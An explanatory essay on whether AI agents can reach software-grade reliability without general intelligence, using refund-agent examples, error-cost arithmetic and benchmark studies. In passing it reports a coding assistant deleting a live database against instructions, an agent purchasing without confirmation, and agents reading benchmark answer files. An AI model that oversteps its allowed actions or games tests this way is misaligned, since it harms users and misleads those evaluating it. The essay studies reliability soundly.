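# Can AI systems become dependable everyday software without general intelligence?

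## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do many kinds of office work, but not yet as consistently as people expect of software. A model that does one task well may fail at a nearly identical one. Researchers and companies disagree about whether better training and engineering can eliminate this inconsistency, or whether some of it will remain until AI systems have something close to general intelligence.

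Suppose an online shop tests an AI system on a routine refund request, in which a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The system finds the order, checks it against the returns policy, refunds the right card and writes a polite reply. Impressed, the managers turn it on for everyone. Over the next month it gets about one request in thirty wrong. Sometimes it refunds a whole order when the customer returned only one of three items, and sometimes it promises a payment and never makes it. A shop with 3,000 requests a day would make about 100 such mistakes daily, without knowing which requests it got wrong. A conventional refund form can't read a customer's letter, but it does the same thing every time it is given the same order number and rule.

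The error rate is hypothetical, but products of this kind exist. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced additions to Amazon Connect Customer, its AI line for customer service departments, as PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

Such a product has two main parts, a language model and a scaffold. The language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. By itself it only produces text. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, limits and checks. When the kettle letter arrives, the scaffold passes it to the model along with the returns policy and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup and returns the result, then the model writes its next request, and the loop continues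 until the refund has gone out. An agent is a language model that works in a loop like this, using tools and acting on the results until it finishes a task. Because the model's output usually involves some randomness, two runs on the same letter can take different steps and occasionally end in different decisions.

In December 2026 the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still sometimes fail at small jobs that a conventional program would never get wrong.

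### Why a demonstration is weak evidence

A clean demonstration shows that an agent can do the job but gives almost no information about how often it will. An agent that errs on one request in thirty has about a 97% chance of getting through a single trial, compared with 99.9% for an agent that errs on one in a thousand. Both will probably look flawless in the demonstration, but the first will make about 33 times as many mistakes with real customers. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in thirty, the shop would need 89 clean runs in a row (the smallest *n* for which (29/30)ⁿ falls under 0.05). For one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000.

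Rehearsal makes this worse. If the presenter can try five times and show the best attempt, an agent that fails half the time still has a 1 − 0.5⁵ chance, again about 97%, of producing at least one clean run.

All of that holds only if the trial cases resemble the real ones. In a demonstration they usually don't, because the presenter picks them. *The Demo That Set a Baseline You Cannot Afford to Run* (2026), a blog post on running agents in production, contrasts the clean, well-formed inputs of a demo with real traffic, which is messy, ambiguous and sometimes adversarial. The shop will get messages from people who ask about two orders at once, paste in the wrong order number, or want to return a gift that somebody else paid for, and from a few who are trying to cheat. Eighty-nine clean runs on cracked kettles would not show whether the system can handle a gift return. Engineers call such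 cases the long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of use.

During a demonstration, a presenter is also watching and will probably stop the agent if it starts to refund the wrong amount, but after launch nobody is watching. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three systems that had seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in deployment. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. These incidents date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but that does not fix tests that were too easy. *New Paper*, a summary for general readers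 by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, compares the usual practice of running a benchmark once to testing a car once in perfect weather and declaring it safe.

The first 90% of a software solution often comes quickly, and the last 10% is usually the hard part that matters. Building a product around a language model makes work on that last part less predictable. An engineer can trace a bug in ordinary code to a line and change it, but a language model has no line that makes it refund all three items. Some of this trouble may fade as developers get used to the tools, though some kinds of product may never get past it.

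Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, describes this last stretch as a "march of nines", from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability, with each step taking as much work as the last. *The Last Mile Problem of AI*, an essay by msukhareva, borrows a term from parcel delivery, where the final leg to the customer's door costs more than any other. The essay, written after the release of GPT-5, also said that AI progress was slowing down, but the models of 2026 have made that claim outdated. The analogy can still hold, because what models can do at their best can improve quickly while how regularly they do it improves slowly.

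### Capability, reliability and unsupervised use

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. One correct refund is enough to show it.

Reliability is a more demanding idea. The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defines it as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues break it into four parts, which they took from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where engineers have had to think about failure for decades:

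- Consistency: the agent gives the same result when it meets the same request again.
- Robustness: it copes when a tool times out, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- Predictability: its stated confidence is informative, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, and reports less confidence on the ones it is going to get wrong.
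- Safety, in a narrow sense: when it fails, the damage is limited.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that for agents that act on the outside world or keep memories, evaluators should ask whether the system can recover from a mistake. It also points out that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, which is a good reason not to treat all errors equally. A success rate counts a refund sent a day late and a £4,000 refund on a £40 kettle as one failure each.

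The success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable, which matters a lot in practice. Suppose two agents are each right 29 times in 30. The first fails only on orders that the customer paid for partly with a gift voucher. Once the shop has noticed this, it can avoid the errors by sending voucher orders to a member of staff. The second agent fails at random, so no routing rule helps, and the shop has to check all thirty decisions to catch the bad one. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish these two kinds of agent. They also argue that reliability is independent of raw capability, since a very capable system can be unreliable and a much weaker one can be highly reliable within its limits, with a pocket calculator as the extreme case.

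How much reliability a job needs depends heavily on whether somebody checks the work. In unsupervised use, no person reviews each output or action before it takes effect, though there can still be spending caps, automatic checks and a weekly audit. The alternative is what Bengio and colleagues call a human in the loop, who approves actions before the system carries them out. If the refund agent only drafts decisions for a clerk to approve, one error in thirty may be tolerable, provided that checking a draft is quicker than handling the request from scratch and the clerk does not start approving everything unread. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a reliability "discount" for tools that assist a person, and they think unattended workflows and customer-facing bots should not get it. "Dependable everyday software" roughly implies unsupervised use, since people do not review every decision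 of a payroll program or a spreadsheet.

### General intelligence

The term "general intelligence" causes most of the confusion. A workable definition here is the ability to learn and handle most kinds of mental work about as well as a competent person, without being engineered for each task. That last condition matters because a new employee can move from handling refunds to booking travel with an explanation and some practice, whereas a refund product needs developers to make the same change.

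There is no agreed definition of general intelligence, and the competing definitions differ in ways that affect the answer. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that matches or beats humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides that adult's cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, based on a theory from human intelligence testing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert surveys commonly define AGI as a system that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to defining general intelligence by counting tasks. He argues, according to *The Rise and Fall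 of G in AGI* (2026), that test performance measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general ability to reason.

Even "as well as a human" is an imprecise standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people vary enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has fixed the list of tasks on which to compare them. Some of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is therefore about definitions rather than facts. In 2023, researchers announced that they had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls that both sides of the ensuing debate largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The same is true of more recent announcements. Daniela Amodei, the president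 of Anthropic, has suggested that some current commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) connects to Claude's performance at coding. Someone could accept her observations about coding and still want a person to check an AI system's work on other tasks, such as handling refunds.

### Three claims that people run together

Whether AI systems can become dependable without general intelligence involves at least three claims, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

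Claim A is that developers can make a product with a bounded job dependable, using models of the present kind plus engineering. The refund agent is an example. It serves one shop, under one policy, with a handful of tools, and its developers can cap the payments and send awkward cases to staff. People who build such systems often say that the trouble lies outside the model. In an interview with the IEEE Computer Society, an engineer named Debnath, describing work with business customers at Amazon Web Services, said that the model performed well but the software around it was missing, such as error handling and a proper record of a task's progress. If Debnath is right, the remedy is familiar software engineering. However, a developer can always reach a high success rate by shrinking the job. An agent that approves only refunds under £10, within fourteen days, after a warehouse scan, is dependable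 because it does no more than the old refund form did. So the claim is interesting only if the product still does most of the work that made someone want a language model.

Claim B is that developers can do the same for an assistant that takes any everyday chore. Products have begun to move in this direction. According to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), Grok Bot now phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who bear legal responsibility for the calls. These chores are not intellectually hard, but nobody can list every chore that users might request. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers cannot anticipate and test every way in which people might use a system. The makers of a general assistant can collect its failures, sort them into kinds and fix the most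 common first, as the refund team can, but users may still bring kinds of chores that nobody has tried.

Claims A and B are the ends of a range, and many products will fall between them, such as an assistant that handles all of a household's bills but nothing else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that replaces the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five levels of generality. A system at the highest level can do every human cognitive task in every domain. Claim B requires only enough breadth that developers can no longer engineer each chore separately, not the highest level.

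Claim C is that anything that achieved B would already count as general intelligence. Anyone who accepts C has to regard "B without general intelligence" as a contradiction, so for them whether B is possible without general intelligence is partly a matter of definition. There is a decent case for C. An assistant that can be trusted with any chore has to learn unfamiliar procedures, remember last month's correction and avoid making things up. Hendrycks and colleagues count the last two among the components of general intelligence, so their definition already includes some of what one would call reliability.

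Against C, their list also includes calculus and musical judgment, which an assistant could lack while handling every errand its owner thought of. The survey definition requires the ability to do whole professions, not just errands. For Chollet, the system's history would also matter, because an assistant trained on nearly every chore might be dependable without being intelligent in the relevant sense. General intelligence would not guarantee dependability either. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, and well-educated adults, who meet the standard by definition, also make mistakes such as sending refunds to the wrong account.

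Definitions cannot settle A or B. Rabanser and colleagues' "gazillion-dollar question" is whether agents will improve across the board through general methods, such as giving a model more computing time per answer or training it by rewarding good results, or whether each weakness will need its own painstaking work. If general methods are enough, B may follow soon after A. Otherwise, dependable products could arrive one job at a time for many years while an assistant for everything remains out of reach.

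## How reliable must software be before nobody has to watch it?

How reliable software must be before it can run unwatched depends mostly on how many steps the job has, how often the job comes up and how much harm a mistake does. An agent that is right 99% of the time would do well at sorting a personal inbox but badly at running a payroll. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the success rate a given job needs.

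### Long tasks and busy days

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the result. If failures at different steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a twenty-step task succeeds 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. To bring the whole task up to 99%, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time, which means making one-twentieth as many errors. (With repeats of one task in place of steps, the same formula gives pass^k, the chance of getting that task right *k* times in a row.)

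Spreadsheets show how quickly small error rates add up. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) estimates that people get 95% to 98% of formulas right. At that rate, a sheet with ten separate formulas has an 18% to 40% chance of containing an error, and one with a hundred has an 87% to 99% chance. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in use found errors in 94% of them. These errors were in what people had typed, not in the spreadsheet program.

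Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains why agents fail more often on longer tasks by assuming that steps fail independently. That is a strong assumption, because real failures tend to cluster. An agent confused by an odd order, for example, may get several steps of it wrong. If each of twenty steps has a 99% chance of success, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere between 80% and 99%, depending on how the failures cluster. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do better still. However, a shop can't expect to eliminate errors by having one agent check another, because failures can also cluster across agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their error rates cannot simply be multiplied.

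How often an agent acts matters as much as how long its tasks are. An agent that takes thirty actions a day will fail about every three days if 99% of its actions succeed, and about once a month if 99.9% do.

| Success rate | Twenty-step task, if this is the rate per step | Time between failures at thirty actions a day | Downtime per year, if this is uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 3 days | 88 hours |
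| 99.9% | 98% | 1 month | 9 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 11 months | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 99.98% | 9 years | 5 minutes |

One failure a month may be fine for a person who can ignore it. But an online shop that handles 3,000 requests a day would still have about three failures a day at 99.9% reliability.

### What a mistake costs

Leaving an agent unattended saves money when the labour cost it saves per task, *s*, exceeds the failure rate, *f*, times the average cost of a failure, *C*. This means *f* must be below *s*/*C*. If handling a refund without staff saves $5 and a botched refund costs $200 in lost goods and complaints, the limit is 2.5%. If the saving is the same but a failure costs $5,000, as a badly wrong tax filing might, the limit is 0.1%.

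The shop's agent gets one request in thirty wrong, or 3.3%. If each mistake costs $200, the shop loses an average of $1.67 per request it hands over, but if each costs $40, it gains $3.67. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, thinks that tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating when reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify. By the formula, a 98% success rate breaks even when a failure costs fifty times the saving per request.

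The average cost can hide rare disasters. Suppose 2% of requests end in a $20 mistake and one in 2,000 ends in a $5,000 mistake. The small mistakes cost the shop an average of 40 cents per request, while the large ones cost $2.50 per request, even though the large ones are forty times less common. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately as a hard constraint. Averages are also a poor guide when one failure could bankrupt the business.

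A company can't count on customers to absorb these costs. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, treats the case as establishing that organisations are legally liable for what their agents produce.

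### When someone checks every output

If an agent isn't reliable enough to run unwatched, a person can check its work, but on many jobs the checking takes up most of the time the agent saved.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts on professional tasks, gives a formula for the expected time a task takes when an expert reviews a model's draft and does the task alone if the draft isn't good enough. The formula is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the share of drafts that pass and *H* the time the expert would need alone. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) discusses the figures for GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025. The expert needs 404 minutes to do the task alone and 109 to review a draft (based on how long graders took), the model needs about 4.5, and 39% of drafts beat the expert's own work. The expected time is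 therefore about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone.

Newer models should pass more often, but that doesn't shorten the review. Even a model that answered instantly and never made a mistake could speed up this way of working by a factor of at most 404/109, or about 3.7.

Supervised AI saves less time on short chores, because most of the work is reading the case, which the checker must also do. If a clerk needs five minutes to handle a refund and four to check one, checking everything limits the speed-up to 1.25 times. If more than one in five of the agent's drafts failed and the clerk had to redo them, using the agent would take longer than working without it. Reducing failures may not reduce the work in proportion. METR warns that an AI system needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways that take longer to fix.

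These sums also depend on the reviewer catching every mistake, which people don't do. Panko reports that in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors. Software inspectors working alone found only 20% to 40%, which is why companies inspect code in teams. Omissions are especially hard to spot, so a clerk skimming the agent's replies would probably notice a wrong amount more readily than a missing item.

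The more errors a review catches, the less reliable the software has to be. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches a share *d* of the errors. The limit on the failure rate becomes (*s* − 2)/((1 − *d*)*C*), ignoring the small cost of redoing work when an error is caught. For the job where a failure costs $5,000, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors raises the limit only from 0.1% to 0.15%, while one who catches 95% raises it to 1.2%.

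An agent that helps a person can usually be less reliable than one that replaces that person, but the difference is large only when the person can check its work easily and effectively. Programmers, for example, can read a suggestion, run it and throw it away. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because people review their output. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

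### How often people get things wrong

People make mistakes at these jobs too, so demanding 99.9% from an agent can seem unfair. In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR mentions unnamed research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Studies of human error give similar figures. Panko puts the error rate at 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions, such as typing a word or pointing at a spreadsheet cell, and at 2% to 5% for tasks that take thought, such as writing a sentence or formula.

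Clinical research offers some of the best data on error rates, because trials depend on accurate records. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed in the data, 0.29% of fields were wrong. When two people typed the same data independently and a third resolved the differences, the rate fell to 0.14%. But when staff picked relevant facts out of medical records, the rate was 6.57%. An agent that reads customers' letters does work closer to picking out facts than to typing, so the typing figures are probably the wrong comparison.

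People's error rates also depend heavily on working conditions. Safety engineers in nuclear power, rail and healthcare use a method called HEART, which starts from a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it for bad conditions. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) report that being unfamiliar with a task can make an error about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times and distraction up to four times. A clerk's error rate on a quiet day may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in the week before Christmas.

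These human errors change the break-even calculation, which so far has assumed a clerk who is never wrong. If the clerk makes equally costly mistakes on 1% of requests, only the agent's extra failures count against it. The agent's break-even failure rate then rises from 2.5% to 3.5% when a failure costs $200, and from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times as high, when it costs $5,000.

I would not lean on that last figure, however — businesses usually don't let one clerk's slip cost them $5,000.

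Businesses check their employees' work by asking for a second signature or reconciling the accounts at the end of the month, so the fair comparison is between an agent's error rate and the human error rate after those checks. An agent's mistakes can also be more alike than people's. A model that misreads a certain kind of order may misread it for every customer who places one, whereas a tired clerk misdirects one refund.

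### Uptime and safety standards

Online services usually state their reliability as uptime. Contracts commonly promise 99.9%, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, or 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes. Uptime measures something different from an agent's success rate. When a bank's website is down, customers can see the problem and try again later. A refund agent with a 99.9% success rate may be available all year and still pay the wrong amount once in every thousand requests, with nothing to show which one.

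Safety engineers set stricter targets for failures with worse consequences. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, relates the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity. Under European rules for vertical take-off aircraft, as reported by the International Federation of Airworthiness, a minor failure may happen once in a thousand flight hours, but in the most demanding category a catastrophic one may happen only once in a billion. US regulations use the term "extremely improbable" for a failure that, by the FAA's definition, nobody expects during the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would log 90 million hours. A failure with a rate of one in a billion hours would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once during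 those hours.

Industrial control works similarly. The IEC 61508 standard sets four safety integrity levels, which get stricter as the consequences of a dangerous failure get worse. At the strictest level, a safety system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Princeton University researchers suggest three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) for agents that run critical infrastructure on their own. Most household chores, such as getting a refund or booking a restaurant, can tolerate far more failures. But an assistant that takes any chore will sometimes get one with serious consequences, such as cancelling an insurance policy, and its average success rate won't show whether it handles those well enough.

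### Failures that give warning or can be undone

Failures cost less when the agent can predict which requests it is likely to get wrong. The shop's agent in the earlier example makes one error in thirty requests, at $200 each. Suppose it passes to staff the tenth of requests where its confidence is lowest, and that tenth includes nine-tenths of the errors it would have made. The shop now saves $5 on only 90% of requests, an average of $4.50, but the remaining errors cost just 67 cents per request. It therefore gains $3.83 per request instead of losing $1.67, even though the underlying model is no more accurate.

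*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person, so a buyer also needs to know what share of the work the system handles without a person.

Mistakes cost less when they can be undone. If staff can reverse 80% of the $200 mistakes for $10 each, the average cost falls to $48 and the tolerable failure rate rises from 2.5% to about 10%. Princeton University researchers consider undo mechanisms especially important for unattended agents, since nobody is there to stop an error before it takes effect. But someone still has to notice the error. The shop will probably find a duplicate payment when it reconciles its accounts, but a refund the agent promised and never sent may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

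## How consistent are today's agents when the same task is repeated?

Most published scores for AI agents are averages over a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An average doesn't show whether an agent would solve the same task again. For example, two agents could both average 80% on 100 tasks, even if one always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

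Researchers distinguish consistent agents from inconsistent ones by running each task several times and reporting two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed.

| Agent | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵) | 33% (0.8⁵) |

Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running each version of a program. A customer service agent gets only one attempt at each refund request, so pass^k is a better guide to how it will do over many requests.

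People can divide the work with the steady agent by taking over the 20 tasks it fails, as they could with the refund agent that failed only on voucher orders. With the erratic agent, they have to check all 100 results.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. They always solve some tasks, never solve others, and solve the rest only some of the time. If an agent averages 80%, its pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, and a single run of the benchmark can't show where in that range it lies.

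### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeated tasks in this way for the study that split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The study circulated as a draft in February 2026 and later appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

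The Princeton team used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps; the team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service, here for an airline whose customers want refunds, changes and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the other 26.

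Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The team set the models' randomness control to zero where a model had one, which left only variation from sources such as rounding differences and server load. It then varied the conditions by rewording each task five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing data formats (for example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM). After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The team computed twelve metrics from the results.

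| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of actions, and in cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, with changed formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result |
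| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

For a single task, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The draft used an incorrect formula. It estimated the spread of results with a method meant for inferring a population from a small sample, which made the spread a quarter too large with five runs. Any task with mixed results then got a negative score, which the software rounded up to zero, so four successes counted the same as three. In effect, the old score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The draft's range of 30% to 75%, which the team's summary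 for general readers repeats, is therefore not comparable with the corrected figures.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 models score between 0.55 and 0.87 for outcome consistency on the corrected scale, averaged over the two benchmarks. At 0.55, two runs of the same task end differently about 28% of the time, and at 0.87, about 8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, which corresponds to about 18%. A model can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate model solved only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80, well above GPT-5.5.

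The study's main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Across the 15 models, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of the difference comes from the reliability scale, since a model that fails most tasks already scores 0.69. A fairer comparison is how much each new model reduced the remaining shortfall from a perfect score. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google has the figures for two Gemini models. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 76.2%, but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, which reduced the shortfall by less than a fifth. The difference was smaller on τ-bench, where errors fell by 37% and the reliability shortfall by about a quarter.

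The February draft covered models released up to January 2026. Among the models added for the final version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, while reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench. GPT-5.5's overall consistency is 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because agents have fewer actions to choose from. That would be encouraging for products with a narrow job and less so for a general-purpose assistant, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and two are too few to isolate the cause.

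While preparing the final version, the team also found that agents had access to GAIA's answers. The file with each question also contained the answer, and the agent could open it. File paths included the benchmark's name, so the agent could identify the test it was taking. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team fixed all three problems. The same audit found bugs in the scaffold, the software around the model, including a missing component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. Some of the failures attributed to the models in the draft were therefore caused by the scaffold.

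### Confidence, wording and model size

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved a lot in recent models, especially Anthropic's, while earlier models were often overconfident. But good calibration alone doesn't help anyone find the errors, because an erratic agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could report 80% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated.

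An agent's confidence can help find errors only if it tends to be higher when the agent succeeds than when it fails, a property called discrimination. The study measures this by pairing every success with every failure and calculating how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has barely changed, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The customer's replies in τ-bench may give the agent a clue that something has gone wrong, which web searches in GAIA don't. Averaged over both benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.54 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.74.

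These scores are too low for the online shop's plan to send staff the 10% of requests that the model is least confident about. The plan was based on those requests including 90% of the errors, which would require a discrimination score of at least 0.83. The best of the 15 models averages 0.75. With that score, the requests sent to staff would include only about 35% of the errors (if confidence scores follow bell curves), and the shop's gain would fall from $3.83 to about 20 cents per request.

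A real business might predict an agent's failures better than the study suggests, because the study tested only agents' own reports of their confidence. Developers can also train a separate program to predict failures from an agent's logs, or have another model judge those logs. The Princeton team left these methods out because it considered them impractical for most users of commercial models.

Rewording a request usually reduced accuracy more than a tool failure did. According to Princeton's tracker, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 98% of its normal accuracy when tools failed but only 85% when instructions were reworded. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 100% and 95%. Most of the loss from rewording was on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start an agent on a different web search, and the misunderstanding then grows with each step. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to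 the same few possible actions. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the rewordings, and some may have lost an important detail, so the true effect of rewording could be smaller.

Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones, but often no more consistent, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always choose the same one. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on long tasks, similarly found that frontier models had the highest rates of "meltdown", up to 19%, because they tried ambitious plans that sometimes got out of control. In the Princeton study, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were usually more reliable than others, though here too the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy.

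Even when two runs reached the same result, they often got there differently. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Costs also varied widely between repeated runs of the same task, particularly on GAIA.

On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. For every model, the most common breach on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

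### Claw-Eval

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times each on a wider range of work. In the largest group, 161 "general" tasks, agents use simulated office services such as email, calendars, customer records and help desks. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1. Most of the score is for completing the task, but one forbidden action, such as emailing someone the agent wasn't authorised to contact, reduces the whole score to zero.

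Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the main test, passing 70.8% of these tasks on all three tries (pass^3) and 80.8% on at least one of three (pass@3). Tasks with video, images or documents were much harder, and no model passed more than 25.7% of them on all three tries.

The researchers then made the simulated services fail at random on up to 60% of calls, either with an error message or a delay of a few seconds. Across the three models they tested, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but its pass^3 still fell to 56.5%, while its pass@3 fell by only about four points.

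Ye and colleagues conclude that faults mainly damage consistency rather than peak capability, but some of that contrast is arithmetic. If an agent's chance of success on every task fell from 90% to 80%, its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (pass@3) would fall from 99.9% to 99.2%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) from 73% to 51%. Any modest loss of accuracy has this effect, whatever caused it. This also helps explain why tool faults look almost harmless in the Princeton study, which used a lower fault rate and compared average accuracy with and without faults. A drop of a few points in average accuracy can mean a much larger drop in the share of tasks that an agent gets right every time.

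The researchers later ran the general tasks on three newer models. Subtracting pass^3 from pass@3 gives the share of tasks that a model solved on some tries but not all.

| Model | Solved all three times | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.2% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.9% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
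| GLM 5 Turbo | 57.1% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 65.8% | 17.4% | 16.8% |

Each new model was more consistent in absolute terms, solving more tasks on all three attempts than its predecessor. But for the Claude and GPT models, the share of tasks solved only once or twice grew more than the share solved every time. Claude Opus 4.8 failed every attempt on less than half as many tasks as its predecessor, but it had more tasks that it solved only sometimes. A business that had been giving staff the tasks the model always failed would have fewer of those, but more tasks with unpredictable results. For GLM, a Chinese model family, by contrast, the share of tasks solved every time rose by 8.7 points, while the share solved only sometimes rose by just 0.6 points, or one task.

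More reasoning can also make a model more consistent, but the gain varies by model. When Ye and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning Gemini 3.1 Pro could do per task from low to high, its pass^3 rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. The same change raised GPT-5.4's pass^3 by only 2.4 points.

Some failures recur on every try. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list has three people called Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three tries because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant. In another task, the to-do list has items due on days that the calendar shows as full, and no model passed on any try. Ye and colleagues count these tasks among the best in the benchmark at separating strong models from weak ones, but the second can't do so because every model failed it.

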